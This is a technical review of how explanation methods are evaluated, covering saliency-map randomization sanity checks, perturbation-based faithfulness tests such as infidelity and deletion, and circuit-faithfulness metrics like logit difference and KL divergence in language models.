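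Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed when the model was randomized. GradCAM combines the activations of the last convolutional layer according to their effect on the class score. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed, even when the network was completely random. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back to the image, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by the GradCAM map. The heatmaps from both methods also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

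For integrated gradients and gradient × image, the result depended on the measure. Similarity stayed high under SSIM, the edge measure and rho computed on absolute values, but rho computed on signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

GradCAM's SSIM scores also conflict with its passing result. On Inception v3, they stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed, so a researcher who used SSIM alone would have had little reason to pass GradCAM.

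### Signed and absolute scores

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already explained the split for integrated gradients in a reply to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline image. If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero whatever the model's weights are, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black.

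Taking absolute values puts all these zeros at the bottom of both rankings, which makes the rankings agree more. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated between the maps, rho is 3z/(3z + (1 − z)²). This is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. With signed scores, the zeros fall near the middle of both rankings and don't add to the agreement.

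Sundararajan and Taly averaged rho over 50 images of digits. They also multiplied images by random numbers, which shows how similar two heatmaps would be if they had only the image in common. They reported the 0.42 in the last column, and the other two values follow from the share of black pixels.

| Scores compared | Rho between trained and randomized network | Rho expected from random gradients |
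|---|---|---|
| Absolute, all pixels | Nearly 1 | 0.99 |
| Absolute, without black pixels | About 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Signed, all pixels | 0.0 | 0 |

In all three rows, the heatmaps are about as similar as random gradients would make them. With absolute values, integrated gradients seems to fail only if the researcher expects a rho of zero. Adebayo and colleagues checked their four measures against random maps, and the similarity was close to zero under each. But those maps did not contain the image, so they are the wrong null reference for a method that multiplies by the image.

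The result with absolute values still matters because many heatmaps show them, and the outline of the digit remains visible even when the network is random. Adebayo and colleagues' warning that visual inspection can mislead therefore holds, but the high rho is not evidence that integrated gradients does not depend on the weights.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues removed the multiplication by the image in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). On Inception, this almost halved the SSIM after randomization, while signed rho was near zero with or without the multiplication. On text, the heatmaps from a BERT model changed completely in both cases, with a median cosine similarity near zero. This is probably because each word's score is a sum over the many numbers that represent the word, so the effect of the multiplication tends to cancel out.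 Their averages come from only ten examples.

### Why noise gets a good score

For one window of two heatmaps A and B, SSIM is

(2μAμB + C₁)/(μA² + μB² + C₁) × (2σAB + C₂)/(σA² + σB² + C₂)

where μA and μB are the mean scores in the window, σA² and σB² are the variances, and σAB is the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The left factor compares brightness and the right factor compares patterns.

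Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise scores best under this formula if the covariance can't be negative. With the means and variances fixed, only the covariance can change the result, and the pattern factor is smallest, at C₂/(σA² + σB² + C₂), when the covariance is zero. A heatmap of independent random numbers has zero expected covariance with any other map, so its expected score is the best possible even though it contains no information about the model.

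The same argument applies to rho and to the squared difference between heatmaps after each map is scaled to have an average squared score of one. This difference is about 2 for unrelated maps whose mean scores are near zero, such as maps of pure noise. Gradients and integrated gradients came close to 2 in Binder and colleagues' experiments.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that faint random noise in an image is enough to change most of the top pixels in its gradient heatmap. A large change after the model's weights are randomized is therefore weak evidence that the heatmap reflects those weights, unless the change is clearly larger than the change from such noise.

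SSIM can also rate unrelated heatmaps as similar when their contrast is low. C₂ is usually the square of 3% of the range, or 0.0036 for scores from −1 to 1. For two unrelated maps, the pattern factor is 0.04 if each has a standard deviation of 0.2 within a window, but rises to 0.82 if each has a standard deviation of 0.02. This may be why GradCAM's SSIM stayed high. GradCAM enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the image, so its scores barely vary within the 5-by-5-pixel windows that Adebayo and colleagues used.

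### The reversal in occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization results with those of an occlusion test, which covers the parts of an image that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. They used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with blurred copies.

The order of the methods reversed between the two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than gradients, gradient × image and integrated gradients in the randomization test, but clearly better in the occlusion test. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs.

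This reversal comes from changing the test as well as the measure, and the occlusion test isn't neutral either. It ranked regions 8 or 15 pixels wide by their average score, which may favor smooth heatmaps over speckled ones. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the covered regions differently would change the results.

Other evidence against Guided Backpropagation doesn't depend on a similarity measure. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the failure of many modified backpropagation methods to the calculation itself. As the scores pass down through the layers, they converge towards a pattern that hardly depends on the upper layers. Methods that use ordinary gradients, or that treat the model as a black box, don't have this problem.

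Both findings can be true. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a heatmap that marks whatever the lower layers respond to will often cover that object. Hiding the object lowers the model's output, even if the heatmap would have looked the same for a different class.

### What a randomized network keeps

Even with a perfect measure, the test would be hard to interpret, because cascading randomization leaves part of the network's behavior intact. Binder and colleagues give three reasons:

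- **Irrelevant features stay irrelevant.** If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing built on top of them can. When the researchers randomized the upper layers of the classifier VGG-16, the surface of a lake and areas of grass had low scores both before and after.
- **Some connections have no weights to randomize.** ResNet networks contain skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. Randomizing one layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should also have stayed similar.
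- **Large activations still dominate.** Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. With random weights, the small group matches a positive contribution from the large group at most about 3% of the time.

When layers are randomized from the top down, a faithful heatmap should stay somewhat similar to the original until the lower layers are random too. A method's heatmap could lose all similarity earlier only if the method were less faithful. Randomizing from the bottom up avoids part of this problem because it removes the strongly activated features first.

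The choice of task also matters. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the tasks in the 2018 experiments confounded the results. They altered the test by combining images with several objects or parts of objects. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Guided Backpropagation passes this altered test.

In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Binder and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the similarity score only to test whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods.

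### A threshold for "changed"

The 2018 paper set no threshold for deciding whether a heatmap had changed. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, counted a heatmap as changed if its SSIM with the original was below 0.99. They randomized one layer at a time in five networks, used 900 ImageNet photographs, and averaged 1 − SSIM over layers and images. A method passed if the average was at least 0.01. All seven methods passed, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which the 2018 paper had found to fail.

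The threshold is very lenient. It comes from a scale on which people rated degraded photographs, where 0.99 or more meant "excellent" similarity and 0.95 to 0.99 meant "good". Averaging across layers makes passing even easier. If randomizing 16 of Inception's 17 layers left the heatmap unchanged and randomizing the other one lowered SSIM to 0.80, the average drop would be 0.012, enough to pass.

The test also needs a baseline. LIME got the maximum score of 1.0 on ResNet-50, but its heatmap could change noticeably between two runs on the same trained network, and the test doesn't subtract that variation.

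The threshold may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the 2018 failures could come partly from a programming error. Sriram and Conati report that Adebayo directed them to Sixt and colleagues' paper, which describes the original implementations of the two guided methods as flawed.

### Corrections for noise

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. Smooth MPRT (the initials stand for "model parameter randomisation test") averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a heatmap into bins, calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase when the network is fully random:

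(entropy after − entropy before)/entropy before

Smoothing raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods but barely changed it for Guided Backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest SSIM gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that smoothing removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

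The entropy version changed the order much more. Guided Backpropagation moved above gradients and SmoothGrad, and a purely random heatmap ranked lower than in the original test. In some settings, though, GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below the random heatmap.

Entropy has weaknesses too. It is computed from a histogram that ignores where the pixels are, so a heatmap that moved from a dog to the background could have exactly the same entropy. The entropy of an already complex heatmap also can't rise much. With 100 bins, the maximum is 4.6, so a heatmap that starts at 4.0 can gain at most 15%, while one that starts at 2.0 can gain up to 130%. Guided Backpropagation may rank better partly because its original heatmaps are simple.

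Hedström and colleagues also tested the reliability of the three versions by checking whether their results stayed stable under tiny disturbances and changed under large ones. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the original version never had the highest score. On ImageNet, though, it always scored less than one standard deviation below the best version, and no version scored above 0.74 out of 1. The explanations from every method they tested changed at least somewhat after randomization, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

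### The test since 2024

Researchers have adopted the entropy version, partly because it needs only two heatmaps per image. *REPEAT* (2024), which estimates the uncertainty of explanations, uses it to save computing time. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies it to satellite and aerial images, alongside a test that uses SSIM to compare heatmaps for the correct class with those for another class. That test also rewards low similarity, so noise would again score well.

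The 2018 verdict on Guided Backpropagation remains influential, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) still use the method as their example of a failed sanity check. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) also accepts that such methods often produce nearly identical heatmaps after randomization, but argues that the heatmaps represent the input information a model uses rather than how much each pixel mattered. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full 2018 comparison with corrected implementations and a baseline for noise.

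A smaller test shows how much the order of randomization can matter when the measure stays the same. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) explains why a model places two images close together or far apart, and reports rho for a comparison of a bee with a fly. For the fourth layer, rho was 0.02 when the researchers randomized from the top down, −0.18 from the bottom up, and 0.92 when they randomized that layer alone. The negative value means that the two rankings are partly reversed, so they are less independent than at 0.02, although −0.18 would rank as the best result if lower were always better.

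## Faithfulness tests that remove or perturb input features

The occlusion test, which ranked heatmap methods in the opposite order from the randomization test, is one of many tests that alter the input and compare the change in the model's output with the attribution. Two such tests can make identical alterations and still give different results for which explanation is more faithful, because they measure the mismatch between the output change and the attribution differently. Their results can also differ because they remove features or average scores differently.

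### What each test measures

In the table, s(x) is the model's score, such as a probability, for the class it predicts. φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and R is the set of the k features with the highest attributions. Removing a feature means replacing it with a neutral value, such as zero or an average color.

| Test | Formula | Better | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over random changes I | Lower | All values, including their size |
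| Faithfulness correlation | Pearson correlation between Σ φᵢ over a random set of features and the drop in s when that set is removed | Higher | All values, but not their overall size |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | Higher | Which features are in the top k |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(only R) | Lower | Which features are in the top k |
| Deletion | Average of s(x without the top j features), for j from 1 upwards | Lower | Order |
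| Insertion | Average of s(only the top j features), for j from 1 upwards | Higher | Order |

Infidelity measures how far the score changes predicted by the attributions are from the actual changes. Faithfulness correlation measures only whether the predicted and actual changes rise and fall together. The order and scores of features within the top k don't affect comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

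Deletion and insertion tests depend on the full feature ranking only if the researcher removes or inserts every feature. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) removed at most 15% of the pixels, which limits the test to the top of the ranking. They also used a reversed version that tests the bottom by removing the lowest-ranked pixels first.

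### A linear model with four features

Suppose a model adds up four features that contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a total score of 10. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when removed. Explanation A has the right proportions but is ten times too large (40, 30, 20, 10). Explanation B is about the right size but slightly noisy (3.4, 3.6, 1.6, 1.4). Infidelity and faithfulness correlation remove one feature at a time, comprehensiveness removes the top two, and sufficiency keeps only the top two.

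| Test | A | B | More faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 607.5 | 0.26 | B |
| Faithfulness correlation | 1.00 | 0.89 | A |
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Deletion | 2.5 | 2.75 | A |
| Insertion | 7.5 | 7.25 | A |

The first two tests use the same removals, so they rank A and B in opposite orders only because their distance measures differ. The reversal comes entirely from the size of the explanations' values. If a researcher first multiplies each explanation by the constant that minimizes its infidelity, A scores 0 and B still scores 0.26.

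Neither test is wrong, because they address different questions. A correctly identifies the most important feature, and B does not. But A is useless for estimating how far the score would fall without the first feature, since it gives 40 when the total is only 10.

Faithfulness correlation also stays the same when a constant is added to every attribution, as long as all the removed sets have the same size. Subtracting 3 from each correct value gives 1, 0, −1 and −2. The correlation is still 1, although the last two features now appear to count against the prediction. Infidelity rises from 0 to 9.

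Real explanations also contain errors of size. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it gives for the features. They measured how well this predictor reproduced the model's outputs on new data, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. Across 13 datasets, SHAP averaged 0.80 and LIME 0.54. When a regression could rescale each feature's effects, SHAP rose to 0.82 and LIME to 0.76. LIME still ranked below SHAP, but the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.06, so most of LIME's deficit came from attributions of the wrong size. Selbæk and Hammer trace this to a penalty in LIME's fitting step that shrinks the attributions.

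### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a faithfulness test as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to aggregate the assessments. They rewrote eight tests in this form and required each rewritten version to rank every pair of explanations as the original does. Six of the eight are close to those in the first table:

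| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size removed | Predicted change paired with actual change | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top k removed | Drop in score | None needed |
| Deletion | Top 1, 2, 3 and so on removed | Drop in score | Mean |
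| Sufficiency | Everything except the top k removed | Drop in score, with a minus sign | None needed |
| Insertion | Top 1, 2, 3 and so on restored | Score | Mean |

This framework makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. For example, comprehensiveness and deletion assess each comparison in the same way and differ only in how many comparisons they make. The framework leaves out tests that change the model, such as those that retrain it without certain features.

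### A model on which three tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features that are either present or absent. These are the scores that matter:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 8, 17, 18 or 19 |
| Only 1 and 2 | 1 |
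| Only 1 and 4 | 5 |
| Only 2 and 3 | 7 |
| Only 3 and 4 | 6 |
| One or none | 0 |

Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The proof compares three explanations, using the top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

| Attributions | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
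| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best under one test, and any two of the tests rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The disagreement is possible because the features interact. Feature 1 seems very important when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. In a linear model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't disagree, because they always add up to the same total (3 + 7 = 10 in the earlier example).

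The distance isn't the cause this time, because replacing squared error with correlation while keeping the single-feature removals leaves the three explanations in the same order as under infidelity, with scores of 1.00, −0.10 and −0.36.

The ranking of the explanations depends on how many top features are removed. Removing only the top feature gives comprehensiveness scores of 12, 3 and 2, which is also the order under infidelity. Removing the top two reverses that order. Averaging the two results gives 13, 9 and 10.5, so the first explanation is best again.

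The proof establishes that such reversals can happen, in a model built for the purpose. It doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict it by proving that a single explanation can be the best under ten faithfulness tests at once, including infidelity, deletion and insertion. But they assume that there is an attribution whose sums rank all sets of features by their effect on the output. No such attribution exists for the four-feature model. Removing feature 1 or 2 alone has a larger effect than removing 3 or 4 alone, so features 1 and 2 would each need a larger attribution than 3 or 4. But removing 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19, compared with 14 for 1 and 2, so the attributions of 3 and 4 would also need to have the larger sum.

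Guo and colleagues also rewrite infidelity as a correlation. Under their version, explanation A in the linear example would be perfect.

### Different meanings or poor measurements

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons faithfulness tests disagree. Researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, make one shared concept precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors.

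They argue that the second reason fits best, because faithfulness is "incompletely specified". An explanation is faithful if it is accurate, but only a definite statement can be checked for accuracy, and a list of attributions doesn't contain one. A reader could take the numbers as predictions of how the score would change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out a few important features. A list of top words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words alone would be enough to produce it. On this view, researchers should choose a test based on how people will use the explanation, for example in credit-denial notices.

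This argument is convincing for the linear example, where each test measures something reasonable. Shanklin and colleagues' other argument is weaker. They infer that the tests define different quantities, instead of measuring one quantity with different errors, because the rewritten tests reproduce the originals exactly. But a poor test can also be reproduced exactly. Their framework also includes only tests that compare the model's score on the original input with its scores on altered ones, so it is unsurprising that all eight share a standard of accuracy.

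The rival view is that some tests are simply poor measurements. Gevaert and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that scores depended heavily on whether the researchers replaced pixels with zeros or random noise, and whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first. The order of removal fits Shanklin and colleagues' view, since it determines whether the test covers the head or the tail of the ranking. The choice of replacement is harder to defend as a difference in meaning, because few readers of a heatmap have a particular replacement value in mind. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this choice could be a matter of either meaning or measurement, depending on the setting.

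### Inputs the model has never seen

Replacing pixels can produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may then drop partly because the image is unusual and partly because information is missing.

Some researchers therefore retrain the model on images with the same pixels removed. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained model can rely on different parts of the image, so the test no longer measures faithfulness to the original model. The retrained model may also learn from the shape and position of the blank areas.

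For *DocXEval*, a benchmark of explanations for models that process documents such as forms and receipts, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) instead tried several replacements for each type of input. They replaced random features and chose the option that lowered the model's performance least, assuming that any extra drop came from unfamiliar inputs. This is a sensible precaution, but a replacement that left some of the information in place would also lower performance less.

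The replacement problem may explain a conflict between deletion and insertion results. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared six heatmap methods on three networks trained on small photographs. It removed or restored up to 45% of the pixels in steps of 5%, filled the gaps with the average color, and measured the networks' accuracy. On all three networks, GradCAM ranked last or next to last under deletion but first under insertion.

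The published deletion and insertion rankings conflict even without GradCAM, which the researchers applied to the first convolutional layer instead of the usual last one. With GradCAM included, Spearman's rho between the two rankings is −0.83 for the normally trained network, −0.89 for one trained on noisy images and −0.71 for a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. Without GradCAM, the values are −0.70, −0.90 and −0.50.

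The two tests differed in the images they used: deletion used images with at least 55% of the original pixels, while insertion used images with at most 45%. Both tests used the same accuracy measure and kind of average, so neither the distance nor the averaging caused the conflict.

In a linear model, the two tests would always agree if they covered the same steps. The conflict therefore requires interaction between pixels, which could be a real feature of how the networks recognize objects or a reaction to the filled-in areas. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the conflict to the filled-in areas, but they tried only one replacement color, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

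DocXEval offers some support for their explanation. It found strong agreement between a deletion test and an insertion-style test it calls sufficiency. Saifullah and colleagues chose replacements that disturbed the models less, and they removed whole words and image patches instead of single pixels. But the models and data were also different, so the replacements may not explain the agreement.

Nielsen and colleagues proposed a test that repeatedly adds a scaled-down copy of the heatmap to the image, instead of removing pixels, and measures how fast accuracy falls. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad ranked in the top two on all three networks. This is weak evidence that they are the most faithful, because a gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the output most. A heatmap with larger values also alters the image more, so explanation A in the linear example would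 have an advantage.

### How often the tests agree

DocXEval compared faithfulness tests across 13 explanation methods, four models and eight datasets. Deletion, the insertion-style test and faithfulness correlation ranked the methods very similarly. Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the attributions of a random set of features add up to the drop in the score, had Spearman correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with the other tests. Infidelity did not correlate with any of them.

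Two of these comparisons help to separate the distance from the removal method:

| Pair of tests | Distance | Alteration of the input | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-N and faithfulness correlation | Squared error and correlation | Same | About 0.5–0.65 |
| Sensitivity-N and infidelity | Squared error in both | Different | None |

Changing the distance lowered the agreement, but changing how the input was altered removed it. The infidelity test in DocXEval replaced the whole input with a noisy version of the neutral one, so it mostly checked whether the attributions had the right total and revealed little about how they were divided among the features. Nearly all the explanation methods also had almost identical infidelity scores, which left little variation to correlate.

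The same test name can also refer to different measures. Sensitivity-N uses squared error in DocXEval, but Gevaert and colleagues describe it as a correlation. Two papers could therefore give different Sensitivity-N results for an explanation whose values are all ten times too large, because squared error penalizes the wrong scale and correlation ignores it.

Selbæk and Hammer used Spearman's rho to compare existing tests with their new one, which rebuilds the model's predictions from the explanation. They calculated a pooled rho by ranking the results from all datasets and models together. They also ranked the four explanation methods within each setting (one dataset, model and data split), calculated rho for that setting, and averaged it over 1,040 settings.

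| Test | Pooled | Within one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.63 | 0.45 |

When results are pooled across settings, infidelity seems almost unrelated to the new test, while faithfulness correlation seems closely related to it. Within one setting, the two measures differ little in how closely they relate to the test. The pooled results probably differ because infidelity depends on the scale of the model's output, so its values aren't comparable between datasets.

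An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two methods have R² values of 0.6 and 0.5 on one dataset, with infidelities of 0.01 and 0.02. On a second dataset, their R² values are 0.9 and 0.8, with infidelities of 1 and 2. The two tests agree perfectly on each dataset, but the pooled rho is −0.6. The value within one setting is the relevant one for someone choosing an explanation method for a particular model.

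Agreement between tests doesn't show which are right. Selbæk and Hammer therefore also damaged explanations and counted how often each test ranked the intact version above the damaged one. They either added noise, measured in standard deviations of each feature's own effects, or shuffled the effects among the feature's values. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
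|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| New test | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |

The shuffled explanation usually got a better infidelity score than the intact one. This is strong evidence that some tests are poor measures of faithfulness, since the shuffled version is not more accurate under any reasonable interpretation of an attribution.

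The fault may lie in how the researchers applied infidelity, though, rather than in squared error itself. They added small random noise to the features, and with that kind of noise, infidelity is suited to attributions that are slopes, meaning the change in output per unit of the feature. SHAP instead gives a feature's whole contribution. If the output rises by 2 per unit and a feature is 3 units above its average, the contribution is 6. Noise of 0.1 changes the output by 0.2, but the formula predicts 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. Selbæk and Hammer converted LIME's slopes into contributions and don't mention converting any contributions back into slopes for this test.

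Such a mismatch would tend to give better infidelity scores to small attributions, whether or not they were correct. That would fit the results in the table. Added noise makes attributions larger on average. Shuffling can make them slightly smaller, because the method fills in values between neighboring points, which no longer resemble each other.

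## Faithfulness of circuits and written reasoning in language models

Researchers who study language models also test explanations that don't score input features. One kind is a circuit, a small set of a model's parts and connections that supposedly performs a particular task. Another is the reasoning a model writes before or after its answer. To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it. To test written reasoning, they delete or corrupt parts of the text, or alter the question and check whether the reasoning mentions the alteration. Most of these tests compare the model's output before and after the intervention, so the result depends on how the researcher measures the difference between the outputs.

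### Five measures of the same change

A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where the logit difference g is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The table shows three decreases in the logit difference. The original output is the first argument of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the total variation distance (TVD) would equal the decrease in the correct answer's probability.

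| Logit difference | Fall in logit difference | Fall in probability | Fall in log probability | KL | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 4 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.011 | No |
| From 1 to −1 | 2 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 | Yes |
| From 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.005 | Yes |

A fall of 2 in logit difference barely changes the probability if the model starts out confident, but changes it by almost half if the model starts out unsure. A fall from 6 to 4 is ten times as large as a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 when measured by logit difference and about twice as large by KL divergence, but only a third as large by probability.

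With a full vocabulary, KL and probability also depend on tokens other than the two answers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.6, the wrong one has 0.2, and all other tokens share 0.2. If an intervention halves both answers' probabilities, to 0.3 and 0.1, the logit difference stays the same, but the probability of the correct answer falls by 0.3 and KL is 0.33. This change matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model produces its whole output, but not to one who wants to know how it chooses between the two answers.

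### Finding the parts that matter

Much of the early research on circuits used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads. Some of these heads copy the correct name to the output, while two "negative" heads make that name less likely.

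Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how the choice of measure affects which heads a researcher finds. Activation patching takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations (the numbers that its parts pass on).
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example with one name replaced by another.
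3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but restore the saved activation of one part.

If restoring part of the model in the third run brings back the original answer, that part matters. Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as detected if restoring it had an effect at least two standard deviations from the average.

With one name replaced in the prompt, logit difference and KL detected both negative heads, but probability missed one. That head's effect on the probability was −0.022, short of the −0.027 cut-off. The corrupted prompt had already lowered the probability of the correct name to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability started at 0.0005, and this measure detected neither head. Logit difference still detected both, because a logit can keep falling after the probability is almost zero.

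A second experiment tested where the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city in "The Eiffel Tower is in". An influential 2022 study by Meng and colleagues had located this recall at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of restoring activations at the last subject token by the effect at the middle ones:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
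|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption, which the 2022 study also used, the two measures rank different tokens first, so the choice of measure matters for that study's conclusion. However, logit difference is hard to justify with noise because it requires a specific wrong answer, such as "Rome" when "The Colosseum" replaces "The Eiffel Tower", and noise doesn't provide one. When the subject is replaced, both measures rank the last token first, but the margin is much smaller under logit difference.

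Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference, considered KL reasonable for finding circuits, and advised against probability. They supported logit difference with the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Logit difference leaves this head out because it helps the model produce a name but not choose the correct one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still describes logit difference as the general recommendation, and notes that no combination of measure and corruption recovers the full known circuit for the names task.

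### KL as the objective of an automatic search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used KL divergence to automate the search for circuits. Their program, ACDC, works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt and calculates how much this raises the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

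ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

No measure was best on every task. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC by how well it recovered circuits that people had found earlier. It did well at completing Python documentation with that task's own measure, but on the names task it did worse with logit difference than with KL. The negative heads, which work against the correct name, may be part of the reason. Removing one raises the logit difference, so a search for a high logit difference would discard it, even though it belongs to the hand-found circuit. KL, by contrast, rises whether a removal helps or hurts the correct answer.

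KL also has numerical problems. In theory, a softmax never gives a token zero probability, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that rounding produces exact zeros in some models, which makes KL infinite. The paper therefore reports only logit and probability differences, but adds that its KL experiments did not lead to different conclusions. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found rounding errors in the KL scores of single connections, mostly in scores below about 10⁻⁶. These errors change which minor connections pass a threshold but have little effect on the order of the most important ones. With 16-bit numbers, the errors degrade the ranking as well.

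### How much of the behavior a circuit recovers

Researchers often test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and reporting what percentage of the full model's logit difference the circuit recovers. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the names circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept this measure but varied how they disabled the rest of the model. They disabled whole parts or single connections, replaced activations with an average or with those from another prompt, and did so at every token or only at the tokens outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

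The order of averaging also mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before calculating the percentage. Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher result when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5, averaging the logit differences first gives 85%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the second calculation. In the actual data, the percentages for some prompts reached tens of thousands.

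An average near 100% can also hide errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on two prompts, and the circuit has 6 on one and 2 on the other. The circuit recovers 100% on average, although it is off by 50% on each prompt. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel out in KL, which averages 0.047 over the two prompts, counting only the two answers.

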